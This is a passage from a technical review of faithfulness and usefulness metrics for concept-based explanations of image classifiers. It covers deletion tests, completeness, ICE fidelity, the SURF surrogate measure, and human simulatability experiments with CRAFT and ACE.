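- RISE averages the class score over random masks that leave the concept in place.

The proof relies on the concepts' contributions to the score adding up. The best pair of concepts to remove must then include the best single one, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Any estimator that sorts the concepts by their contribution is therefore optimal. For the toy photograph, gradient × input and occlusion give exactly 2, 2 and 3. RISE gives 4.5, 4.5 and 5, which ranks the concepts in the same order.

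Fel and colleagues proved that the same four estimators reach the maximum correlation of 1 for μFidelity. The general condition is stricter here because μFidelity depends on the sizes of the importances, not only on their order. The importances must equal the contributions up to a positive factor and an added constant.

The plain derivative, on which TCAV is based, is not on the list. At the penultimate layer it equals a concept's weight and ignores how much of the concept is in the image. It ranks the wing first and ties beak and water, which gives an area of 10.5 or 11.5 depending on how the tie is broken. The derivative identifies the concept that would raise the score most per unit, but a deletion test measures the effect of removing concepts already in the image. VarGrad does even worse. It measures how much the derivative varies under small disturbances, and because the derivative of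 a linear function is constant, it gives every concept an importance of 0.

Sobol indices are also missing from the list, but they satisfy the condition if no concept counts against the class. The contributions are then all positive or zero, and squaring them preserves their order.

The guarantee does not hold at earlier layers. For example, a class might get 6 points if a beak, a wing or both are present, plus 1 point for water. Occlusion gives the beak and the wing an importance of 0 each, because removing only one of them doesn't change the score. It therefore removes water first, and the scores are 7, 6, 6 and 0, with an area of 15.5. Removing the beak, then the wing, then water would give 7, 7, 1 and 0, with an area of 11.5.

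The theorem also implies that deletion tests at the penultimate layer are less informative than they appear. Multiplication is enough to find the best ranking, so a low area confirms only that an estimator sorts concepts by contribution, not that the concepts are good. For example, a dictionary could combine everything that raises class A into a single direction. Removing that direction first would give 7, 0, 0 and 0, an area of 3.5, which is lower than the area for any ranking of beak, wing and water, even though "whatever raises class A" explains nothing. Researchers who compare methods with different concepts need to check separately that a low area does not come from such a direction.

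Fel and colleagues also ran the three tests with eight estimators at four depths of a ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. Results were better at layers closer to the output, which is partly why they recommend using the last layer for explanations. Some of the improvement may come from the task being easier, since the part of the network after a late layer is simpler.

### Keeping or removing a few concepts

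A deletion area has no obvious scale, so one can judge whether a fall in accuracy is large by comparing it with the fall after removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top concepts for an image, and a comprehensiveness test, which removes them.

The model, MM-CBM, turns the image and each class name into lists of concept values. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the five largest products to get the class score, after adjusting for the lengths of the lists. These products are also the importances of the concepts. With all concepts kept, the model classified 81.74% of the images correctly on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB. The table gives its accuracy in per cent when Shi and colleagues kept or removed a few concepts.

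| Dataset | Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 47.44 | 18.34 | 59.91 | 74.51 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 70.73 | 36.15 | 31.62 | 62.48 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 79.16 | 54.91 | 12.87 | 47.80 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 81.72 | 76.42 | 3.86 | 22.08 |
| CUB | 1 | 40.36 | 19.21 | 43.16 | 58.79 |
| CUB | 2 | 62.28 | 38.91 | 20.90 | 41.19 |
| CUB | 3 | 72.59 | 57.24 | 7.58 | 27.24 |
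| CUB | 5 | 76.46 | 75.04 | 2.02 | 8.51 |

The random control is hard to beat because it draws only from concepts that contribute positively to the prediction. A typical prediction has about ten of these, so five random picks will usually include some of the top five. Even so, removing the top three concepts on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 35 points more than removing three at random.

The figures for keeping five concepts are less impressive than they look, because recovering almost exactly the original accuracy was close to inevitable. The class score only ever uses five products, so keeping the five largest should leave the winning class's sum unchanged, while other classes' sums can only fall. The results for one to three concepts are more informative, mainly because they show that this model's predictions depend on very few concepts.

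The random control is also limited because it matches the number of concepts removed but not their size. Top concepts contribute more, so removing them usually changes the input to the model's final step more, and a larger change might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A second control could match the total amount removed, for example by comparing one large concept with several small ones. Neither control would detect a wrong name. If the model relied on a "webbed feet" concept that actually responds to water, that concept would pass both tests as easily as a correctly named one.

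### No neutral value for an absent concept

All these tests assume that a researcher can remove a concept. Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear how to do this. The replacement value must eliminate the concept completely without affecting any other, and the usual choices do not guarantee this.

Zero seems a natural value for a removed concept in the toy classifier because the example assumes that 0 means "none". Suppose the typical bird photograph has beak 2, wing 0 and water 2. A researcher could instead remove a concept by setting it to its typical value. For the photograph with beak 2, wing 1 and water 3, removing the beak this way leaves A's score unchanged, removing the wing lowers it by 2, and removing the water lowers it by 1. The wing is now the most important concept, whereas the water was when removal meant setting a concept to zero. Both rankings are valid, but they rest on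 different comparisons. Setting concepts to zero compares the photograph with an empty scene, while using typical values compares it with an ordinary bird picture, which is probably the comparison a user has in mind when asking why the classifier chose A.

The theorem of Fel and colleagues assumes a baseline of zero. Its "optimal" estimators are optimal for that baseline, so the theorem does not show which comparison to use.

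Removing one concept can also weaken another, because the directions that NMF finds need not be at right angles. If "water" and "sky" point in similar directions, subtracting the water component from an activation also shortens it along the sky direction, even though the researcher has set only the water coefficient to zero.

Grey pixels are no more neutral than zeros. Grobrügge and colleagues note that many fill colours themselves affect a network's predictions. If a grey patch covers a bird's beak, the network could respond to it as it would to a stone, and the class score might then fall because of that resemblance rather than the missing beak.

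A more principled alternative is to average the model's output over many values that the concept could plausibly take. Kumar and Ahuja consider this more accurate but computationally demanding, because it requires averaging over a very large number of possible inputs.

### Unrealistic images and activations

Even with a sensible baseline, the altered input may be unlike any training image, and networks are reliable, if at all, only on inputs similar to those they were trained on. If the score drops when the beak is removed from a picture of a bird, the hole left in the image may account for more of the drop than the missing beak. Kumar and Ahuja extend this objection from pixels to concept values and weights, because changing either can also produce activations that no real image would cause.

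They also cite an experiment on heatmap-style explanations that makes the problem look more serious. The researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. An explanation based on those inputs then looked harmless, although the model still used undesirable features of the real ones.

The objection is weaker at the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum and so responds predictably even to unusual inputs. If the water concept contributes three points, removing it lowers the score by three, whether or not any photograph could produce the resulting activation. The result may still describe a situation that never occurs, but the unpredictable behaviour that Kumar and Ahuja warn of requires a non-linear part of the network after the point of removal, as in pixel tests.

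Concepts can also produce unrealistic activations even before any are removed. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA can reconstruct activations as negative numbers, although many networks set negative activations to zero. They measured how far reconstructed activations lie from the nearest real ones, with a lower score being more realistic. On ResNet50, PCA scored 0.36, while NMF and clustering both scored 0.29.

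Shi and colleagues found that values intended to correct a bottleneck model's concepts can reduce its accuracy. They replaced all of an image's concept values with ones and zeros from automatically produced labels, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 58.6% on CUB. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar form of the input, the loss of information about how strongly each concept was present, and concepts that the labels had missed, but the experiment does not separate these causes. A much gentler change, which raised only the values of concepts labelled as present, increased accuracy to 87.1% on ImageNet and 83.2% on CUB.

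### Four ways to make removal fairer

**Inpainting**, which MCD uses, fills the hole with content inferred from the rest of the picture. The result looks more natural than a grey patch, but Grobrügge and colleagues object that the fill may restore what the researcher meant to hide. If a bird's beak is removed, for example, the inpainting program is likely to paint a new one. The class score then barely changes, and the beak looks unimportant. Programs that generate more convincing images can also take a lot of computation to train.

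**Masking** is meant to keep the removed area from affecting the network's output. HU-MCD uses a scheme by Balasubramanian and Feizi that passes the image and the mask through the network together and discards, at each layer, the values that depend only on hidden pixels. At the mask's edge, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels, the original scheme pads the visible area with averages of nearby pixels. Around a tightly cut-out car tyre, this padding could produce a uniform patch and erase the tyre's shape.

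Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the mask only after the first layer has processed the unmasked image, so a narrow band around each segment also affects the result. For segments larger than a quarter of the image, they shrink the visible area so that a stretch of background does not reveal the outline of the object next to it. They describe this as pragmatic but not flawless. Masking is easier with vision transformers because they divide the image into patches and can omit some of them.

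Retraining lets the model adapt to the missing concepts. Shi and colleagues compared it with plain removal when they shortened MM-CBM's concept list. With 50 of the 370 CUB concepts, accuracy was 10.1% after plain removal and 38.6% after retraining. Failure to adapt therefore accounted for more than 40% of the accuracy lost under plain removal. The gap was smaller on ImageNet with 500 of 4,751 concepts, where accuracy was 63.9% after plain removal and 69.3% after retraining. With 2,000 concepts, plain removal did slightly better than retraining.

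But retraining produces a different model. If red wings and water nearly always appear together, a model retrained without water can rely on red wings and do just as well. Its accuracy then suggests that water was unimportant, even though water contributed 3 of the original model's 7 points. Retraining measures whether the remaining concepts contain enough information for the task, which is useful for evaluating a concept list but is a poor test of an explanation of the original model.

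**Realistic changes** to an image avoid the problem, when they are possible. The FunnyBirds program can redraw a bird without one of its parts, so Elisha and colleagues used it alongside their pixel tests. On 500 images, they compared ConEx with five heatmap methods, scoring whether an explanation covers all the important parts, whether it covers only those parts, and whether it distinguishes between classes. ConEx scored 0.78, 0.64 and 0.92, and the best heatmap results were 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88.

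The lead is small, but it does not depend on how a network reacts to grey patches. Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the five body parts as its concepts, so the result supports the way ConEx assigns importance to known parts but does not test whether it can discover the right concepts.

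## Faithfulness measured by rebuilding the model's output

Deletion tests alter a network's input, weights or activations, so a bad score can come from the alteration instead of the explanation. The alternative is to leave the network alone, compute an output from the explanation, and measure how far it lies from the network's real output. Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness by this distance. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$, $E(x)$ is the explanation and $s$ is the surrogate, then

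$$\text{Faith} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,d\big(f(x),\ s(E(x))\big)\big]$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images. A value of 0 means that the surrogate reproduces the model exactly.

Suppose an explanation of the toy classifier gives beak, wing and water the weights 1, 1 and 1 for class A and 2, 1 and 0 for class B. The real weights are 1, 2 and 1 for A and 2, 0 and 0 for B. For the photograph with beak 2, wing 1 and water 3, multiplying the explanation's weights by these values and adding the results gives A 6 points and B 5, while the real scores are 7 and 4. A is still the top class, but it leads by one point instead of three. Whether the explanation counts as faithful depends on $s$ and $d$, which researchers have chosen in several ways.

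### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced ConceptSHAP in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Their completeness score measures how much of a model's accuracy survives when the second part of the network has only the concept values $c(x)$ to work from. A function $r$ turns these values back into an activation, which goes through the second part $g$ as usual:

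$$\eta = \frac{\sup_r \Pr\big[y = \arg\max_k g_k(r(c(x)))\big] - a_0}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max_k g_k(h(x))\big] - a_0}$$

Here $y$ is the image's true label, $a_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_r$ means the score uses the best possible $r$. In practice, the researchers train a small network with 500 hidden units as $r$. With 50 classes, guessing is right 2% of the time. If the model is right on 90% of images and the rebuilt version on 72%, completeness is (72 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.80.

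The completeness score can reveal that a concept is missing even when the concepts already found look relevant. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of three concepts is present, and each concept appears independently in half of the images. Any two of the concepts predict the answer no better than guessing, so their completeness is 0. All three have a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP divides this credit by averaging each concept's gain over every order in which the concepts can be added. Only the last concept added raises the score, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. TCAV might miss all three, because it relies on a derivative and the relationship here is not linear.

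Yeh and colleagues tested the idea on generated images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. They searched for five concepts with high completeness and showed participants example patches for each. Participants identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means clustering and 3.0 for ACE. Only eight people judged each method, and the shapes were distinct and independent, which is seldom true of parts such as wings and beaks. Still, the result is decent evidence that searching for completeness finds concepts the model needs. In a later review, Yeh and colleagues suggest that TCAV users also check the completeness of their hand-labelled concepts and label more if it is low.

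Completeness has a drawback as a measure of faithfulness because it compares the surrogate with the true labels instead of the model's predictions. If the model and the surrogate each classify 90% of images correctly but get different ones wrong, completeness is still 1 even though they disagree on 20% of images.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) adds that training $r$ can take a long time. For a single yes-or-no concept and a two-class model, it derives a formula that uses the model's own predictions and needs no training. The formula amounts to guessing the model's most common answer for inputs with the concept, and its most common answer for inputs without it. For example, if half the photographs show a white belly, and the model predicts A for 90% of those and 20% of the others, guessing A for the first group and B for the second matches the model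 85% of the time.

### Completeness from the weights

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* computes completeness from the model's last layer, with no images or labels. It splits a class's weight vector $w$ into a part that the concepts can express and a remainder $w^{\perp}$ at right angles to all of them:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

In the toy classifier, class A's weights have a squared length of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. An explanation with only beak and water leaves out the wing, so its completeness is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33, although these two concepts contribute 5 of the photograph's 7 points. An explanation with only the wing has a completeness of 0.67 but accounts for 2 points. Completeness therefore measures how much of the class's weights the concepts cover, which may differ greatly from how much they contribute to the output for a particular image.

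Like ICE, MCD splits each class score into a sum of concept contributions, a remainder and a constant. This sum would be exact even for random directions, because the remainder takes up whatever the concepts miss. The paper presents the split as a guarantee that the explanation relates to the model, but the strength of that guarantee depends on the size of the remainder, and completeness was only 0.5 in the paper's experiments. In one example, a photograph of a police van, the concepts included windows, blue lights and tyres. Only the remainder counted against "police van", and it has no clear meaning to a user.

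### ICE's two fidelity measures

Zhang and colleagues did not need to train a function to rebuild activations, because the factorisation behind ICE already provides one. They feed the rebuilt activation into the second part of the network and compare the result with the original output in two ways:

$$\text{Fid}_c = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{k}_i = k_i\}}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}_r = \frac{\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\sum_i |y_i| + \epsilon}$$

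$\text{Fid}_c$ is the share of the $n$ images for which the surrogate's top class $\hat{k}_i$ matches the model's, $k_i$. $\text{Fid}_r$ is the relative error in the score $y_i$ of the image's true class, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Unlike ConceptSHAP's completeness, $\text{Fid}_c$ compares the surrogate with the model itself.

Kumar and Ahuja restate the relative error as an average of one ratio per image, so their values aren't comparable with those from the original formula. If two images have scores of 10 and 1 and the surrogate is off by 1 on both, the original formula gives 2/11, or 0.18. The average of the two ratios is higher, at 0.55, because an image with a small score counts as much as one with a large score.

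Zhang and colleagues calculated both measures for ResNet50 networks on ImageNet and CUB, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Both improved as they added concepts. They also suggest avoiding unfaithfulness altogether by replacing the network's final layers with the surrogate, so that the explanation describes the last step exactly. With at least 30 concepts from NMF or PCA, this reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%.

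Neither measure would detect the error in the toy explanation. The amounts of beak, wing and water completely determine the activation, so ICE's surrogate would rebuild the activation and apply the model's real weights to it. It would get 7 and 4 regardless of the importances shown to the user.

### A weighted sum as the surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), follows from three requirements. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, it should use everything in the explanation, including the importances, and the distance should cover all classes instead of just one. They therefore compute the score of class $k$ as a weighted sum of its concept values:

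$$\hat{y}_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, c_{kj}(x)$$

$c_{kj}(x)$ is the amount of class $k$'s concept $j$ in the image, and $\alpha_{kj}$ is the importance the explanation assigns to it. The last layer of most image classifiers has the same form, so a correct explanation of that layer can get a perfect result. SURF then measures two errors over $n$ images and $C$ classes, one on the scores $y$ and one on the probabilities $p$ that the model derives from them:

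$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i,k}|y_{ik} - \hat{y}_{ik}| \qquad\qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i,k}|p_{ik} - \hat{p}_{ik}|$$

In the toy example, both scores are off by 1, so the mean absolute error of the scores is 1. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives class A a probability of 0.95 for the real scores and 0.73 for the surrogate's. The probability error is about 0.22, the amount of probability that the surrogate shifts from class A to the other class.

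The two errors have opposite weaknesses. Adding 5 to the beak's weight in both classes, as in the earlier example, gives a mean score error of 10 but changes no probability. When a model assigns one class a probability near 1, even large mistakes about the other classes barely change the probability error. Scores also have no fixed scale, so a score error of 1 can be serious for one network and negligible for another, whereas the probability error always lies between 0 and 1.

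### Checking the measures with random explanations

The faithfulness of a typical explanation is unknown, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose ranking by faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101. In the perfect explanation, each class had a single concept, whose direction was that of the class's weight vector and whose importance was the vector's length. A second explanation kept these directions but replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third also randomized the directions. A sound measure should rate the perfect explanation best and the fully random one worst.

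The table gives the share of images for which the rebuilt output has the same top class as the model's, followed by the probability error, averaged over ten runs. Kumar and Ahuja trained one version of ConceptSHAP's rebuilding network to match the model's probabilities, using cross-entropy, and another to minimise the absolute error.

| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
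| ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, absolute error | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate failed because it gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did worse, rating the perfect explanation as very unfaithful, and the version trained with cross-entropy preferred the fully random one. The random explanation may have scored higher because random directions still preserve some information about an image, as the bottleneck models built on random strings showed, and a rebuilding network with a million parameters could learn to exploit it. The perfect explanation probably scored badly because training failed to find a function that rebuilds the correct scores, although one should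 exist. The setting was also unusual for ConceptSHAP, whose rebuilding network normally receives all concepts at once, not one per class.

Only SURF put the three explanations in the right order, but the check favoured it, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate and ICE's measures were not designed to evaluate importances. The check still shows that a good ICE or ConceptSHAP score is no evidence that the importances shown to a user are right.

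In SURF's own results, the surrogate with random importances still picked the model's top class 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top class is a very lenient test. The probability error was only slightly lower for correct directions with random importances (0.862) than for complete nonsense (0.883).

The explanation with a perfect score would be useless to a reader, because its only concept for a heron is "whatever raises the heron score". The same kind of direction can also get the best score on a deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend pairing SURF with a separate analysis of interpretability.

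### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods with five concepts per output. The table shows their results on Caltech-101. The last row repeats the results for the fully random explanation from the check, which used the same network. Rank correlation compares the surrogate's ranking of the classes with the model's.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Score error | Rank correlation |
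|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.002 |
| Fully random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The choice of distance matters a lot, since ICE matches the model's top class on 98.9% of images but has a probability error of 0.628. The bottom four methods all have a larger score error than the random explanation, which uses random directions with random importances.

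Part of this is due to units. SURF multiplies concept values by importances, but not every method's importances are meant to be used as weights. CRAFT's are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. In the toy classifier, these are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53 for class A, and 1 for the beak in class B. Multiplying them by the concept values gives class A 2.3 points instead of 7, and class B 2 points instead of 4. The probability error is 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the explanation with wrong weights, even though the Sobol indices rank the concepts correctly. On Caltech-101, CRAFT's surrogate usually found the right top class, but its probability error was no better than random, as one would expect if its scores were too close together. Multiplying all of a method's scores by one fitted number before measuring the errors would help separate this problem from a wrong choice of concepts.

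The second task used a smaller network, MobileNetV2, to predict face attributes in CelebA. MCD did best, with a score error of 2.83 and 96.6% agreement with the network on the attributes, ahead of the sparse autoencoder (3.16 and 81.9%) and ICE (5.55 and 76.1%). CDISCO and ConceptSHAP agreed with the network about half the time, as random guessing would.

On CelebA, CRAFT's surrogate agreed with the network only 19.6% of the time, so reversing all of its predictions would have given about 80% agreement. CRAFT's concept values and Sobol indices are never negative, so their weighted sum can count only in favour of an attribute. A surrogate that nearly always predicted "present" would agree this rarely if the network predicted that about a fifth of the attributes were present. If this is the reason, the low agreement reflects CRAFT's lack of negative importances more than the quality of its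 concepts.

The third task was to estimate people's ages from their faces with a vision transformer, and only two of the methods could run on it. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's average error was 5.14 years, so the sparse autoencoder's surrogate gives a rough account of the network's estimates, though the discrepancy is too large to ignore.

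Results on Caltech-101 also varied with the network. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on two other networks, VGG11 (0.567) and InceptionV3 (0.226), but on VGG11 it matched the top class on only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. The finding that every method has sizeable errors therefore seems more robust than the exact ranking. The test set is also small. Kumar and Ahuja set aside a fifth of the images for it, then balanced it across the 101 classes. The smallest classes have only about 40 images, so the test set probably has no more than about eight different images for some classes.

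### More concepts, more faithful?

More concepts should allow a closer reconstruction of the output, but they also make an explanation harder to understand. Most researchers have simply picked a number, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. Grobrügge and colleagues derive it for HU-MCD from the average number of segments in an image.

Kumar and Ahuja measured SURF on Caltech-101 as they increased the number of concepts. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. This qualifies the claim that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD, which Grobrügge and colleagues based on deletion and insertion tests.

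This result for ICE differs from the steady improvement Zhang and colleagues found. They limited the possible top classes to five and calculated the relative error only for the true class, while SURF includes every class. ICE finds a class's concepts in images of that class, so additional concepts probably help to rebuild those images but do little for images of other classes.

Comparing methods at the same number of concepts also favors MCD and HU-MCD, because each of their concepts can contain many directions and SURF's surrogate uses a separate importance for each direction. Five of their concepts can therefore give the surrogate far more numbers than five ICE concepts do. In an activation with 2,048 numbers, even a random direction accounts for 1/2,048 of a class's squared weights on average, so a concept with many directions gains some completeness from its size alone. Matching the methods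 by number of directions would be fairer.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at which the improvement levels off. This is better than picking an arbitrary number, but it is based only on the model and not on what people can understand. People in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the lists grew, so if a method's improvement levels off at 30 concepts, there may be no number that makes its explanations both faithful and readable.

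### Does a surrogate have to be simple?

Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate represents the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the model's output. If that reasoning requires a trained network, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the prediction.

This argument is convincing against ConceptSHAP's rebuilding network, which can find patterns in the concept values that no user would notice. It is weaker against ICE. At the last layer, rebuilding the activation and applying the class weights are both linear steps, so they can be multiplied together in advance to give one weight per concept, as in SURF. Kumar and Ahuja count about 614,000 arithmetic operations for ICE's surrogate and 200 for theirs, but combining the steps removes most of that difference. The main difference between the two measures is that SURF uses the importances shown to the user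 and checks every class.

The argument is doubtful as a description of what readers do. With five concepts for each of 101 classes, SURF's surrogate multiplies and adds 505 pairs of numbers per image, which nobody does in their head. Kumar and Ahuja did not test how people use explanations. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, the interface did the arithmetic, but participants still often failed to recognise the concepts in the picture. SURF skips that recognition step by giving the surrogate exact concept values.

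A weighted sum is also not always the easiest rule to understand. The rule "yes, if an odd number of these three features is present" is short and clear, but no weighted sum reproduces it. The three correct concepts would therefore score as unfaithful under a linear surrogate, even though their completeness is 1. The better reason to use a simple surrogate is that it cannot supply information or computation missing from the explanation.

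### Methods judged on a task they were not designed for

ICE and CRAFT extract concepts to rebuild the activations of images from one class. Their developers could object that SURF tests instead whether these concepts reproduce the scores of all classes. On Caltech-101, only one of each image's 101 scores is for the class the model predicted. The other 100 are computed from concepts found in images of other classes, such as piano concepts applied to a photo of a crab. Kumar and Ahuja themselves give this mismatch as a main reason for the large errors.

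Other methods were tested without parts of their original design. ConceptSHAP is designed to achieve completeness with its full set of concepts, but the benchmark kept only the top 5 of 100 for each class. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero because a user could not interpret it.

The objection is partly valid. An explanation that covers only the evidence for "heron" need not predict the piano score, and a large SURF error does not show that its concepts are wrong. But users often want to know why the model chose a heron instead of a crane, and this depends on both scores. Removing MCD's remainder is also fair, since an explanation should get credit only for the information it gives the user. It would help to report the errors for the predicted class and its closest rival separately from the average over all classes, because SURF's current errors can't distinguish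 an explanation that gets those two scores right from one that gets none right.

### Only the last layer

SURF covers only the step from the last layer's activation to the class scores. This step is a weighted sum, so a good result means that an explanation reproduces a sum whose exact weights anyone can already read from the network. Most of the processing happens earlier, and SURF does not examine how the network computes the concept "webbed feet" or whether water also activates it.

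Most current methods are applied to the last layer anyway, so the restriction excludes only a minority of them. An explanation that fails even there can hardly be called faithful. But SURF can't evaluate concepts found at intermediate layers, and Kumar and Ahuja call extending it to those layers important future work. MCD's developers suggest approximating the rest of the network by a linear function around each image, which might make a weighted sum usable at those layers, though only as an approximation.

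ICE's measures and ConceptSHAP's completeness already work at earlier layers, because they pass the rebuilt activation through the rest of the real network. A researcher studying an intermediate layer can therefore use them to check whether the concepts preserve the information the network uses, but has to test the concepts' importance scores another way, such as by removing concepts.

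## Usefulness measured with human participants

Experiments that use real readers instead of a surrogate usually measure simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output. An explanation is useful on this measure if people who have studied it predict the model's output on new images better than people who have not.

The images have to be new to the participants, who could otherwise remember the answers. Participants predict the model's output rather than the true label, so if a model calls every animal on snow a wolf, the right answer for a husky on snow is "wolf".

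### Training people to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed an experiment of this kind. Each participant goes through three rounds. In each round, they study five images with the model's predictions, then predict the model's output for seven new images. The five studied images stay available during the test, so memory matters less. Each participant belongs to one of three kinds of group:

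- The explanation groups see an explanation with every training image, each group from a different method.
- The baseline group sees only the images and the predictions.
- The control group sees an uninformative heatmap, which marks the parts of the picture that naturally catch the eye and ignores the model.

The control group sees uninformative heatmaps because any extra picture on the screen might make people look more carefully. If real explanations helped only in this way, these heatmaps would help as much.

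Participants don't see explanations during the test, because an explanation could reveal the model's prediction. Suppose a method coloured its heatmaps red whenever the model predicts "wolf" and blue whenever it predicts "husky". Participants who saw these colours during the test would make perfect predictions without learning anything about how the model works. Concept-based explanations reveal the prediction even more easily, because it is almost obvious from a list of concepts and their contributions to "wolf". Without explanations in the test, participants have to work out a rule during training and apply it themselves. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, participants could consult the explanation while guessing, so the study measured how well people can apply an explanation, which is easier than learning from one.

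The utility score after $K$ training images compares two groups' accuracy:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained on $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained on the same images without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall score combines the three rounds.

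Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 of them for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. They tested six heatmap methods but no concept-based explanations.

### CRAFT on huskies, leaves and foxes

Fel and colleagues later ran the same experiment with CRAFT and ACE. All three tasks have two classes:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers had deliberately biased the model, which decides by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
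- **Leaves.** The model distinguishes two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so a participant has to notice finer details such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confuses these two species, and the task is to understand its mistakes.

In the husky and fox tasks, the model misclassifies half of the images shown. A participant who ignored the model and always named the animal correctly would therefore score 50%.

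On the husky task, participants with CRAFT explanations correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the model's outputs in the three rounds, an average of 94.5%. The baseline group's 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% average 61.6%. CRAFT's utility score is the ratio of the two averages:

$$\frac{94.5}{61.6} \approx 1.53$$

The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, followed by the utility score. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are heatmap methods. "CRAFT, concepts only" leaves out the heatmaps that normally show where each concept is in the image.

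| Training with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6%, 1.00 | 75.2%, 1.00 | 59.9%, 1.00 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 58.6%, 0.95 | 76.7%, 1.02 | 56.1%, 0.94 |
| Saliency | 65.6%, 1.06 | 84.8%, 1.13 | 60.0%, 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%, 1.20 | 85.0%, 1.13 | 55.6%, 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%, 1.34 | 82.6%, 1.10 | 53.7%, 0.90 |
| ACE | 71.0%, 1.15 | 78.6%, 1.05 | 47.0%, 0.78 |
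| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8%, 1.38 | 84.6%, 1.12 | 52.8%, 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 94.5%, 1.53 | 86.1%, 1.15 | 52.2%, 0.87 |

The utility scores are hard to compare between tasks because the highest possible score depends on the baseline. Perfect predictions would score 1.62 on the husky task but 1.33 on the leaves. A clearer measure is the share of the gap between the baseline and 100% that an explanation closes. CRAFT closed 86% of this gap for huskies and 44% for leaves.

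On the husky task, participants who saw CRAFT explanations were 12 points more accurate than those who saw Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method, and 23.5 points more accurate than those who saw ACE. However, the full CRAFT explanation also includes heatmaps. Participants who saw only CRAFT's concepts were just 2.4 points more accurate than those who saw Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 22 people in the group. The experiment therefore supports combining concepts with heatmaps more than using concepts alone.

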